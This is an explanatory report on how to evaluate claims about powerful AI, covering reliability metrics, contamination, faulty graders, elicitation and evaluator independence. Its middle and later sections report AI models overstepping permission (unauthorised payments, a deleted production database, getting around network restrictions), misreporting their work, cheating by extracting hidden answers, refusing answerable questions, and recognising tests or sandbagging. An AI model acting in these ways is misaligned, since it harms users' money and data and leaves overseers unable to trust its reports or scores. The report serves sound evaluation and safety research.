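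Evaluators could also repeat the work with two copies of the same Claude version, giving one only the published literature and the other the group's findings as well. If only the second copy succeeds, the findings were necessary. Both copies would have to work offline, because the answer is now public.

Whatever such a review found, the group had already decided these enzymes were worth four years of study. On the strict reading, Nobel-level work includes choosing a promising question, and here people had at least made a large start on that. The public evidence from this case supports Claude's usefulness to biologists well, but only weakly supports the claim that it can do biology autonomously.

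### One engineer and fifty workflows

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, was originally written mainly in the language Zig. In 2026 one engineer supervised about 50 AI workflows (organized sequences of work by agents) that ported it to another language, Rust. One could credit the port to an engineer using powerful tools or to AI working under a single supervisor.

The ratio of 50 workflows to one person isn't enough to judge the system's autonomy without knowing what the person did. An engineer who divides the port into 50 pieces, decides their order and writes instructions for each has planned the project. A system that works "much like a highly capable employee" should be able to do that planning when told only that the company wants Bun in Rust. The engineer might also have discarded bad versions, which is selection, or fixed places where two pieces didn't fit together, which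 is rescue.

The verdict also depends on whether evaluators count workflows or ports. Suppose each workflow has a 90% chance of finishing without a rescue, independently of the others. Someone who counts workflows would report 90% autonomy. The chance that the whole port needs no rescue is

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$$

Both numbers describe the same work, but Anthropic's claim is about long tasks. The long task here is the port, so the 0.5% is the relevant figure. Evaluators should decide what counts as one task before they start, or a company can improve its score by splitting the job into smaller pieces.

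The engineer's total hours would help put a failure in perspective. If the port would have taken a team 4,000 hours and the engineer spent 80, people spent 2% of the time they otherwise would have. That would be a very large saving even if all 80 hours went into rescues. But the total wouldn't show whether the agents could have finished without the engineer, because a single decision about how the Rust code should handle memory might take ten minutes and determine whether months of work succeed.

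A controlled version would be fairly simple to run. The evaluators would choose an unfamiliar program of similar size, give the system the code and a one-sentence request, and have an engineer answer questions from a prepared sheet. The system would have to divide the work, start its own workflows and combine the results. Porting a program, like the MirrorCode tasks, suits AI unusually well. If a system needed frequent rescues even on a port, it would be unlikely to manage for weeks on a job with no original to copy.

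## Reliability over repeated runs

A system that ports a program without human help once may fail at the same port the next time. AI models usually pick their words partly at random, and one different word early in a job can lead to a different plan. Developers can turn this randomness off in some models, but tiny rounding differences, which depend partly on how busy the servers are, can still make two runs diverge. Evaluators therefore need to run each task several times and decide how to combine the results.

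### Three ways to count successes

| Measure | What it is | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | The share of all runs that succeed | How often should a user expect a run to succeed? |
| pass@k | The chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks | Can the system do the task at all, if something can pick out the good attempt? |
| pass^k | The chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks | Can a user count on the system every time? |

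Programmers already used pass@k for code, because automatic tests can discard the bad attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) added pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent gets only one attempt at each customer's request. In the benchmark, an AI agent handles requests for an online shop or an airline while another AI model plays the customer. A program then checks the agent's answers and compares the final database with the correct one.

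Suppose two systems process building permits for a city, and both have an average success rate of 80%. System A has an 80% chance on every application. System B always gets four kinds of application right and always gets a fifth kind wrong, the kind with more than one owner. If the five kinds are equally common, the pass^5 values are

$$\text{A: } 0.8^5 \approx 33\% \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{1+1+1+1+0}{5} = 80\%$$

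Once the city knows which kinds of permit system B gets wrong, it can leave the other four kinds to B and give the rest to a clerk. With system A, the clerk has to check everything. But if checking takes little work, A may be the better choice, because its pass@5 is 99.97% and B's is still 80%.

A and B are the two extremes. For an average success rate $a$, pass^k can't be lower than $a^k$ or higher than $a$. Real systems fall in between. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs on the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had had the same success rate on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%.

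Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, tested a system that answers questions about products by searching the documentation. Li asked it 739 questions ten times each. It found the correct page at least once for 69.4% of the questions but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. Companies could mistake it for a consistent system because it behaved like system B on about four fifths of the questions, always or never finding the page. On the rest, its results varied between runs. One common cause was that the agent started with a different number of parallel searches.

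Evaluators can estimate pass^k without running each task in separate batches of *k*. If a task has $c$ successes in $n$ runs, Yao and colleagues take the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes, and average it over the tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If a system succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% success rate to the fifth power would give 33%, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average, because a few lucky successes raise the fifth power more than the same number of unlucky failures lower it.

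### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a system completes $n$ independent runs without a failure. If its true success rate were $p$, it would do this with probability $p^n$. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is above $p$, evaluators need $p^n$ to be at most 5%, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}$$

| Success rate to show | Runs needed with no failure | Time if each run lasts a day | Runs needed with one failure allowed |
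|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 2 weeks | 22 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 2 months | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 10 months | 473 |

Doing 299 day-long runs one after another would take about ten months, which is longer than many AI models stay current. Evaluators can instead run 299 copies at once and finish in a day. Grading would still take about 1,200 hours if two specialists each spent two hours on every result, as in the plan for long tasks. A human baseline of the same size would take more than a year of one professional's working time.

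A perfect record is also a harsh requirement. A system with a true success rate of 99% would fail at least once in 59 runs about 45% of the time, even though its success rate is far above the 95% the evaluators want to show. If they plan 93 runs and allow one failure, the same system would pass about 76% of the time. They have to choose the number of runs and allowed failures in advance, since anyone who keeps running the test until a long enough streak of successes appears will eventually get one.

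The meaning of a clean record depends on how the tasks were chosen. If system B processes 59 single-owner applications, it succeeds every time, and evaluators learn nothing about the kind it can't do. Fifty-nine applications drawn at random from the city's files would very probably expose the weakness, although only about a dozen would be of that kind. The runs also have to be independent. If evaluators start 59 copies on the same afternoon and a website goes down, all 59 may fail for the same reason.

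### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between March 2024 and May 2026. The Princeton researchers divided reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measurements in total:

- *Consistency:* whether the system gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. They ran every task five times.
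- *Robustness:* whether it still succeeds when something harmless changes. They reworded instructions, changed the format of dates and data, and made a fifth of tool calls run into faults such as timeouts.
- *Predictability:* whether its confidence matches its results. After each task, the model rated its own chance of being correct from 0 to 100.
- *Safety:* how often it breaks a rule, and how bad the consequences could be. Another AI model read the logs and looked for violations such as refunds of the wrong amount.

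They used 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The other 24 of the original 50 airline tasks contained errors.

For a task with observed success rate $\hat p$, outcome consistency is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Zero successes also give 1, so a system that fails every run is perfectly consistent by this measure. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent solved 16.7% of its tasks and scored 0.80 for outcome consistency. The most accurate agent solved 80.0% and scored only slightly higher, at 0.85. For a test of Anthropic's claim, pass^k is more useful because it counts only consistent success.

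Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over about two years while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run.

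The improvement in reliability looks small partly because of the scale. The overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and every agent on the tracker already scores between 0.84 and 0.99 on robustness, so a third of the score has little room to rise. Overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 across the 15 agents, so the most reliable agent falls short of a perfect score by less than half as much as the least reliable one. But the most accurate agent fails only about a quarter as often as the least accurate one, so reliability still lags accuracy when both are measured by distance from a perfect score.

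The lag is well supported for these models on these two benchmarks. It is less certain for other kinds of work, because each benchmark used only one harness, and for newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra, which the study doesn't include. The researchers also turned off the models' randomness where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

In November 2026, Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced a newer test of 544 elementary questions, some with images. It measures whether models answer the questions and slight variations of them correctly every time. In one question, the model must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Google reports significant progress over the previous six months, which suggests that reliability on simple questions may be improving faster than the Princeton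 results imply. But a model that answers such questions correctly every time can still be erratic over a day of work.

Longer tasks seem harder to do reliably. Across ten models in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. The four models that did best on long tasks also varied much more from run to run on them than on short ones. The other six varied less because they mostly failed, so evaluators who looked only at variation would have preferred the worse models.

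Part of the reason may be that agents get worse as a job goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a first error. It also argues that every model must fall below any fixed level of reliability if the task is long enough, because the chances of error compound. That argument works only if errors stay uncorrected. An accountant who finds and fixes a typing error can still deliver correct accounts, and a system that checks its own work could do the same.

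### Failures that a success rate misses

Suppose two systems each process 100 invoices with a 90% success rate. One flags 14 invoices as doubtful, including 9 of its 10 mistakes, and the other flags none. With the first system, a clerk who reviews the 14 flagged invoices misses only one mistake. With the second, the clerk has to review nearly all 100 to be sure of missing no more than one.

Noticing one's own failures involves two separate skills. A system is *calibrated* if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It *discriminates* well if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. System A could state 80% for every permit and be perfectly calibrated without showing the clerk which ones to check. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing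 gives 0.5. The most accurate agent on the tracker scored only 0.54, and the best score was 0.75. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA has not.

Rare, costly mistakes are harder to measure. If a system fails in 5 of 100 runs and each failure costs $100, the total loss is $500. A system that fails only once in 100 runs, but deletes a customer database when it does, might cost $50,000. Rabanser and colleagues recall that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

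Averages hide such mistakes even when evaluators look for them. One agent on the tracker broke a rule in 6% of its tasks, with medium severity on average, and still scored 0.97 for safety. The Princeton researchers therefore leave safety out of their overall score and treat it as a separate limit. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly describes agents' failures as mostly harmless but occasionally catastrophic, and recommends measuring the whole run, not just the final result.

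Ordinary runs can't rule out a very rare mistake. To show that a system deletes the wrong database less than once in 10,000 jobs, evaluators would need about 30,000 runs without a deletion. They can learn more from fewer runs by setting up situations where the mistake is easy to make. Researchers at Texas A&M University built 108 offline tests of this kind from reported accidents with AI agents, according to HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト*. Each test had a matching version without the suspected cause, and a program checked the files and data for damage.

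The researchers reproduced the original damage in 96 of the 108 tests, though sometimes only by using older or weaker models or adjusting the setting. Of five current models, the worst repeated the mistakes about 30% of the time. In 62 tests, the system faced no attacker, only ordinary traps such as a test database that was also the live one, or a payment in a different unit. Most of the damage still occurred when the instructions repeated a rule such as "do not change this". Evaluators can use these tests to compare a system with professionals who face the same traps. The results don't measure how often such accidents happen at work, because that depends on how common the traps are.

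### Acting without permission

An agent can produce the right result and still do something the user never allowed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in τ-bench could return a customer's order without the required confirmation and still get full credit, because the program checks the final database and the agent's answers, not whether the customer agreed.

OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026 it said that it had shelved the model's planned October release (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* adds that the model was better than the company's earlier models at finishing demanding work from start to finish without human help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't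 done, and worse at staying within the actions they had permitted, which OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It sometimes carried on without asking for permission, or tried to use outside tools and services when this could be unsafe.

The improvement and the deterioration may be connected. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to push through obstacles. If a hotel website rejects the user's card, for example, a persistent system might try another card stored in the browser. If the booking went through, it would count toward the system's success rate even though the system had no permission to spend that money.

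OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model, so its decision to pause is good evidence that the problem was real. The news reports give no rates, so the size of the problem is unclear. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the agent that got around OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September was a different model.

Evaluators can measure such behavior directly, for example by letting the system reserve a conference venue but not pay for one, then having the venue demand a deposit halfway through. A good employee would ask the client. Paying is a violation even if the venue turns out to be perfect, and giving up without asking is too cautious. A reviewer should also compare the system's final report with the log of its actions, since a supervisor who reads only the report can't correct what it leaves out.

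If 85 of 100 runs end with a good booking and 9 of those 85 include an unauthorized payment, the success rate for Anthropic's claim should be 76%. Some benchmarks already grade both correctness and safety, including *ShellBench* (2026) for its 100 everyday tasks. Each new version needs its own test, because the deterioration at OpenAI appeared between a model and its immediate successor.

### As reliable as a good employee

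Anthropic compared powerful AI to "a highly capable employee", and no employee succeeds every time. People typically score above 90% on GAIA, according to Rabanser and colleagues, and the students who tried OSWorld solved about 72% of its tasks. A rule that the system must succeed 99% of the time at everything would therefore exclude the people the system is supposed to resemble. Office workers are not held to the standard of American aviation regulators, who aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

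As with the two-week jobs, the system should succeed about as often as experienced professionals do at the same work, but that isn't enough. *New Paper*, the Princeton researchers' blog post about their study, observes that when people call a coworker reliable, they mean more than that the coworker is usually right. A highly capable employee also warns the manager about doubtful work, asks before spending money, and very rarely does serious damage. Evaluators should record all of these for both the professionals and the system, and require the system to be about as good on each. Otherwise, a system could make up for hidden mistakes by being fast or accurate elsewhere.

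A human baseline may also underestimate real employees, who know the job and can ask a colleague or correct a mistake the next day. The word "highly" also suggests comparing the system with the better professionals rather than the average one.

For routine work, these considerations point to a success rate well above 80%. Suppose an employee does 20 routine jobs a week. At 80%, four go wrong every week, compared with one a week at 95% and one every five weeks at 99%. Few managers would describe an employee as highly capable if four routine jobs went wrong each week, especially if the employee didn't notice. A reasonable minimum is 95% for routine jobs, if the system flags most of its failures, and 99% for irreversible steps, such as sending a payment. These thresholds are judgments, and a measured human baseline should replace them wherever one exists. A 50% or 80% time horizon, however long,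 shows much less reliability than these thresholds require.

Evaluators also need to compare the system's consistency with that of professionals, but a person who repeats the same job five times will remember the answer. Evaluators could instead write five versions of each of 20 routine jobs, varying the names, amounts and small complications, and give all 100 to the system and to several professionals. Suppose the system and one professional each succeed at 96. If the system's four failures are all on one job, it did 19 of the 20 jobs correctly in every version. If the professional's four failures are on four different jobs, the professional did only 16 correctly in every version. The system would then be more consistent, and a manager could plan around its one weakness.

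The same weakness could be more serious if the system replaced a whole department. Every copy of system B would mishandle a permit with two owners and none would catch the mistake, whereas human clerks make different mistakes and some of them would notice a colleague's. Anthropic's 2025 description doesn't require many copies, so their shared mistakes are no reason to fail the system on that claim. But a city that wanted to replace all its clerks should ask for more reliability than it expects from any one of them.

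## Whether a score shows the ability

Running a task many times reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't remove an error that recurs in every run. A system trained on the answers to a bookkeeping test could pass 59 runs in a row without being able to keep books. If a harness cuts off the bottom half of every invoice, a system that keeps books well could fail all 59. Evaluators who trust these scores could announce powerful AI before it exists in the first case and miss it in the second.

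### Answers in the training data

*Contamination* is the presence of test tasks or answers in a system's training data or in sources it can look up. It is a serious problem for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real repairs to public software. The system gets a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and hidden automatic tests check its fix. The original repairs are all on the web, so a developer can easily train on them by accident.

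OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for such memories. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem's description, for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce both from a problem's identifier alone.

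This is strong evidence that the models' training data included some of the problems. It doesn't show how much of the models' scores came from memorization, because a model may have memorized a repair that it could have worked out anyway.

### Faulty graders

OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 of the problems, which its older o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the description, such as a particular function name, so a correct repair that used a different name would fail.

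If a system without inside knowledge fails all 82, it can score at most about 84%. The top score at the time was 80.9%. The 84% is only a rough ceiling, because a lucky guess can pass a strict test and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems. But a score well above it would be suspicious, since the easiest way to supply an unstated name is to have seen it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled the required detail from the software's release history. Faulty tests lower the scores of systems that haven't seen the answers, which gives a larger advantage to systems that have.

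OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers counted 249. Some tests were again too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers considered insufficient checking the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

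The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so by their count the model passed at least 105 broken ones. By the AI-assisted count, it passed at least 56. Some of these passes may be incomplete repairs, and others may be correct repairs that happened to satisfy an unreasonable test. Nobody can tell how many reflect real skill without reading the code.

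### Finding the answer during the test

A system with web access can find leaked answers even if it never saw them in training. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require searching the web, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports two corrections to the model's scores on it. In one, a better detection method flagged three more answers that the model had reached in an unintended way. Anthropic marked them as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

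In a version with several agents working together, Anthropic flagged 11 answers. This time it blocked the leaked material and reran the questions, and the agents still got 8 of the 11 right. Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got 5 of 11 right.

The leaks barely affected the scores, but the repeated runs show that a system that finds a leaked answer may also be able to answer correctly without it. Repeating the question with the leak blocked avoids the risk of either underestimating the system by marking the leaked answer wrong or overestimating it by accepting that answer.

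### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A system can also raise its score by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer.

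METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways, which differ only in how they treat the cheating runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

At 40 hours a week, these horizons are about a day and a half, nearly two weeks and nearly seven weeks of work. The scoring rule alone could therefore determine whether the model seems able to do work that takes weeks. A horizon of 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

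Suppose a system attempts 20 long tasks, completes 8 honestly, fails 6 honestly and cheats on 6. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If evaluators discard the six tasks where it cheated, the rate is 8 out of 14, or 57%. That figure would be fair if the discarded tasks were of average difficulty, but they may well be harder, because the system may cheat more often when it is stuck. METR had a severe form of this problem, because discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several informative long tasks.

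A test of Anthropic's claim should use the 11.3-hour figure, because the claim is about completing work and a system that cheats hasn't completed any. Like a good employee, a system can take a shortcut and still give the client a correct result, for example by filling a spreadsheet with a script instead of the mouse. But if it copies the expected answer out of a hidden file, the client gets a program that works only in the test.

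However, the model may be capable of more than the 11.3 hours it has demonstrated, because it might have honestly completed some of the tasks it cheated on if cheating had been impossible. METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators should therefore close the loophole, state clearly what the task forbids, and run the task again.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend led it to doubt that GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of other models. That is a good reason to distrust the 270-hour figure in particular.

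### Weak elicitation and small budgets

*Elicitation* is the effort evaluators spend on prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out a system's best performance. If they spend too little, the score will be lower than the ability. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured how much one part of this effort matters by running five models in three harnesses on the same questions:

- *A simple loop,* in which the model alternates between thinking and acting.
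- *Three roles,* in which the model plans, acts and rates its own progress.
- *A plan first,* in which the model writes a complete plan before it can use any tools.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's scores with its best and worst harnesses differed by 28 percentage points, excluding runs affected by a software defect. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. The simple loop had a different set of tools, which may explain part of these gaps.

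Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but Opus 4.7 gained the most of the three Anthropic models from a structured harness on the harder questions. One independent researcher's study of one benchmark can't establish a general rule, but it gives evaluators no reason to assume that better models will make elicitation unnecessary.

More thorough elicitation can matter even more. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

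A small token budget has a similar effect. Anthropic limited how many *tokens*, or short pieces of text, Claude Opus 4.6 could process on each BrowseComp question. Most questions didn't need the full allowance, but on very hard ones the model did much better with 10 million tokens than with one million. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from the larger limit. Evaluators who chose their budget by testing Sonnet 4.5 would have concluded that one million tokens was enough, and so would have underestimated Opus 4.6.

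Maximum settings aren't always best, either. Opus 4.6 did better on BrowseComp with its extended thinking mode turned off.

### Refusals

A model may know an answer and refuse to give it. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on weapons-related knowledge, later versions of the model scored low on three tasks because they often refused. A "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes the model avoid harm, didn't refuse and scored well. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one, apparently for a similar reason.

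Refusals could distort a test of Nobel-level biology. If a model answers 30 of 50 virology questions correctly, gets 5 wrong and refuses 15, its score is 60%, although it was right on 86% of the questions it answered. The 86% may overstate its ability if the refused questions were harder. Evaluators can give those 15 questions to a version without safeguards and report its result separately. If only that version passes, the company has a system with the ability, but its customers don't have access to it.

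### Models that recognize a test

*Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming, for example to avoid new restrictions. A model that sandbags only during tests must be able to recognize them, and there is good evidence that current models often can.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to say which of 746 records of AI conversations and computer work came from tests and which came from ordinary use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record from ordinary use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family.

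This skill may depend partly on recognizing style. Every judge, whichever company had made it, found that records produced by Claude models looked more like ordinary use. Li and colleagues corrected for some of this effect. They also questioned the models directly, so their results show that models can recognize a test when asked, but don't show that models think about it unasked or change their behavior.

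Some models say, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite two findings from 2025. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of its runs in some scenarios. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. These rates probably understate how often models recognize a test, since a model can do so without mentioning it.

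Anthropic tested whether recognizing a test lowers Opus 4.6's scores. Researchers weakened the patterns inside the model that correspond to being in a test, then gave it two sets of biology questions. Its scores didn't change significantly. Weakening one of these patterns did moderately increase bad behavior in Anthropic's safety audits, so test awareness seems to have affected how the model behaved more than what it could do. The biology result is only moderate evidence, because in another test the same method left a good deal of unspoken test awareness in place.

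Anthropic also had another model check 1,000 records from its tests of dangerous abilities, and researchers reviewed the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging. They then looked for tasks on which later versions of Opus 4.6 did clearly worse than earlier ones, since sandbagging that developed during training might show up as a decline. They found eight out of about 200. Refusals explained three, and Anthropic suspected harmless variation in two others but did not fully understand the cause. It acknowledged that subtle, unspoken sandbagging could escape such checks.

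*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models underperformed more when researchers used prompts to make them more aware of being tested. In programming, however, models wrote that they intended to underperform but still produced correct code. These experiments show that researchers can provoke sandbagging, but they don't show that models do it in ordinary tests.

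The evidence that models recognize tests is much stronger than the evidence that they fail them on purpose. It is also easier to imagine why a model would deliberately fail a test of weapons knowledge than one of bookkeeping. Recognizing a test might even raise a model's score, if it prompts the model to look for weaknesses in the grader. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol both reason a good deal about its test environment and cheat in it.

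### 62.7% or 99.9%

The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles are simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out, and scores well by solving levels in few moves compared with people. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the puzzles, reports results on hidden games for two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It designed the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, to be the same for every company's models. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its models.

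| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Approximate cost | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

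The argument for using the 62.7% score is that it comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every model. If each company used its own harness, a higher score might come from better software around the model. Deciding what to remember is also part of learning a new game, and the Standard harness leaves that to the model. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the puzzles under these conditions.

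The case for 99.9% is that the people who set the human baseline kept their memories between moves. The Standard harness is a bit like making someone play chess with only a notepad to recall their thoughts from earlier moves. OpenAI complained about this in July, before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the harness kept its reasoning and condensed old moves instead of deleting them. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, and other developers can turn them on.

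The 99.9% wasn't a lucky pick from the table either, since Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting in the Provider Adapter.

The 99.9% should count toward a claim that some system has an ability. Evaluators test a model together with its harness, and this harness uses general features that OpenAI hadn't built for these puzzles. The claim then applies to the model and harness together, so OpenAI would have to use the same harness in every other test of the package. If a developer had written the games' rules into the harness, the developer would have done part of the learning, and the score shouldn't count.

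The fair comparison uses scores from the same harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

Even a fair comparison can mislead people about what the models can do. In the Standard harness, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, about half of Astra's 62.7%, but TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia. The gap in the Standard harness may partly reflect how well each model performs after losing its reasoning.

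Both figures may be better than a typical person's. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, although Astra's results are for different games. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the puzzles have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world.

### Countermeasures

Private, freshly written tasks are the best protection against contamination. ARC Prize tests models on hidden tasks for this reason, and its sponsors, which include AI companies, get no privileged access to them. Evaluators can also estimate how much exposure has helped by giving the system 100 public tasks and 100 new ones of the same kind. Suppose it solves 85 of the public tasks and 72 of the new ones, while professionals solve 70 of each. The professionals' equal scores suggest that the new tasks aren't harder, so exposure probably explains much of the system's 13-point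 drop. The margin of error is about 11 points, so the true drop could be anywhere from about 2 to 24 points.

To catch cheating and looked-up answers, evaluators need to read the *transcripts*, the full records of what the system did. Anthropic has a model flag suspicious transcripts from Humanity's Last Exam, and people check the flagged ones. An improved version of this process later found three cases that the original had missed. Evaluators can estimate how many cases they miss by planting known examples. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted cheats, or 80%, then finding 12 real cases would suggest that there were about 15 in total. Evaluators should also read a sample of ordinary passes and failures to check whether the grader rejects good work or accepts incomplete work.

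Trying several harnesses protects against weak elicitation, but picking the best score on the final test tends to overstate the model's ability. Suppose five harnesses each have a true success rate of 50%. On 100 tasks, the best of the five will score about 56% on average by luck alone, if their results are independent. Two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW call rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves "benchmaxxing". Evaluators should compare harnesses on practice tasks, choose one, and use only that one on the final test. They should let the developer propose a harness before it sees any of the final tasks.

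Evaluators should also fix the budget in advance and repeat part of the test with smaller and larger budgets. If success rises from 40% at $50 per task to 52% at $150 and then to 53% at $500, more money would probably change little. If it reaches 64% at $500 and is still rising, the score is only a lower bound on the system's ability. The cheapest run can also score highest, as it did with the Standard harness in the ARC-AGI-3 table.

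Sandbagging is the hardest error to rule out. Evaluators can make test tasks look like ordinary work, for example by copying the untidy files and casual requests of a real office, and then compare the results with the system's performance on similar jobs for customers. If the system regularly completes a kind of job for customers but fails it in the test, evaluators should distrust the test score, whether the cause is sandbagging or a poor harness.

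## Who runs the test and what they may see

Evaluators need private tasks, full transcripts and sometimes a version of the model without safeguards. The company controls the model, and it may also pay the evaluators, lend them computers and read their report before anyone else. Calling an evaluator "independent" is therefore too vague, because a team can depend on the company in some respects but not others.

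### Six parts of independence

Suppose an outside team tests whether a system can do a bookkeeper's job. Readers of its report should ask six questions:

- *Who pays?* A team that needs next year's contract has a reason to be gentle this year.
- *Who chooses the tasks?* A company that picks the accounts can pick the kind its system handles well.
- *Who holds the answers?* A developer with the answer key can train a model on it.
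- *Who runs the system?* Whoever runs it sets the budget and the harness, and knows about failed runs that never reach the report.
- *Who may redact?* A company that can remove evidence can leave readers with a conclusion they cannot check.
- *Who decides on publication?* A company that can block reports can let only the favorable ones through.

The right to block reports can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten teams test a system that isn't good enough, and each has a 10% chance of passing it by mistake. The chance that at least one team passes it is

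$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

The company could publish that report and block the others.

### Who held the answers to FrontierMath

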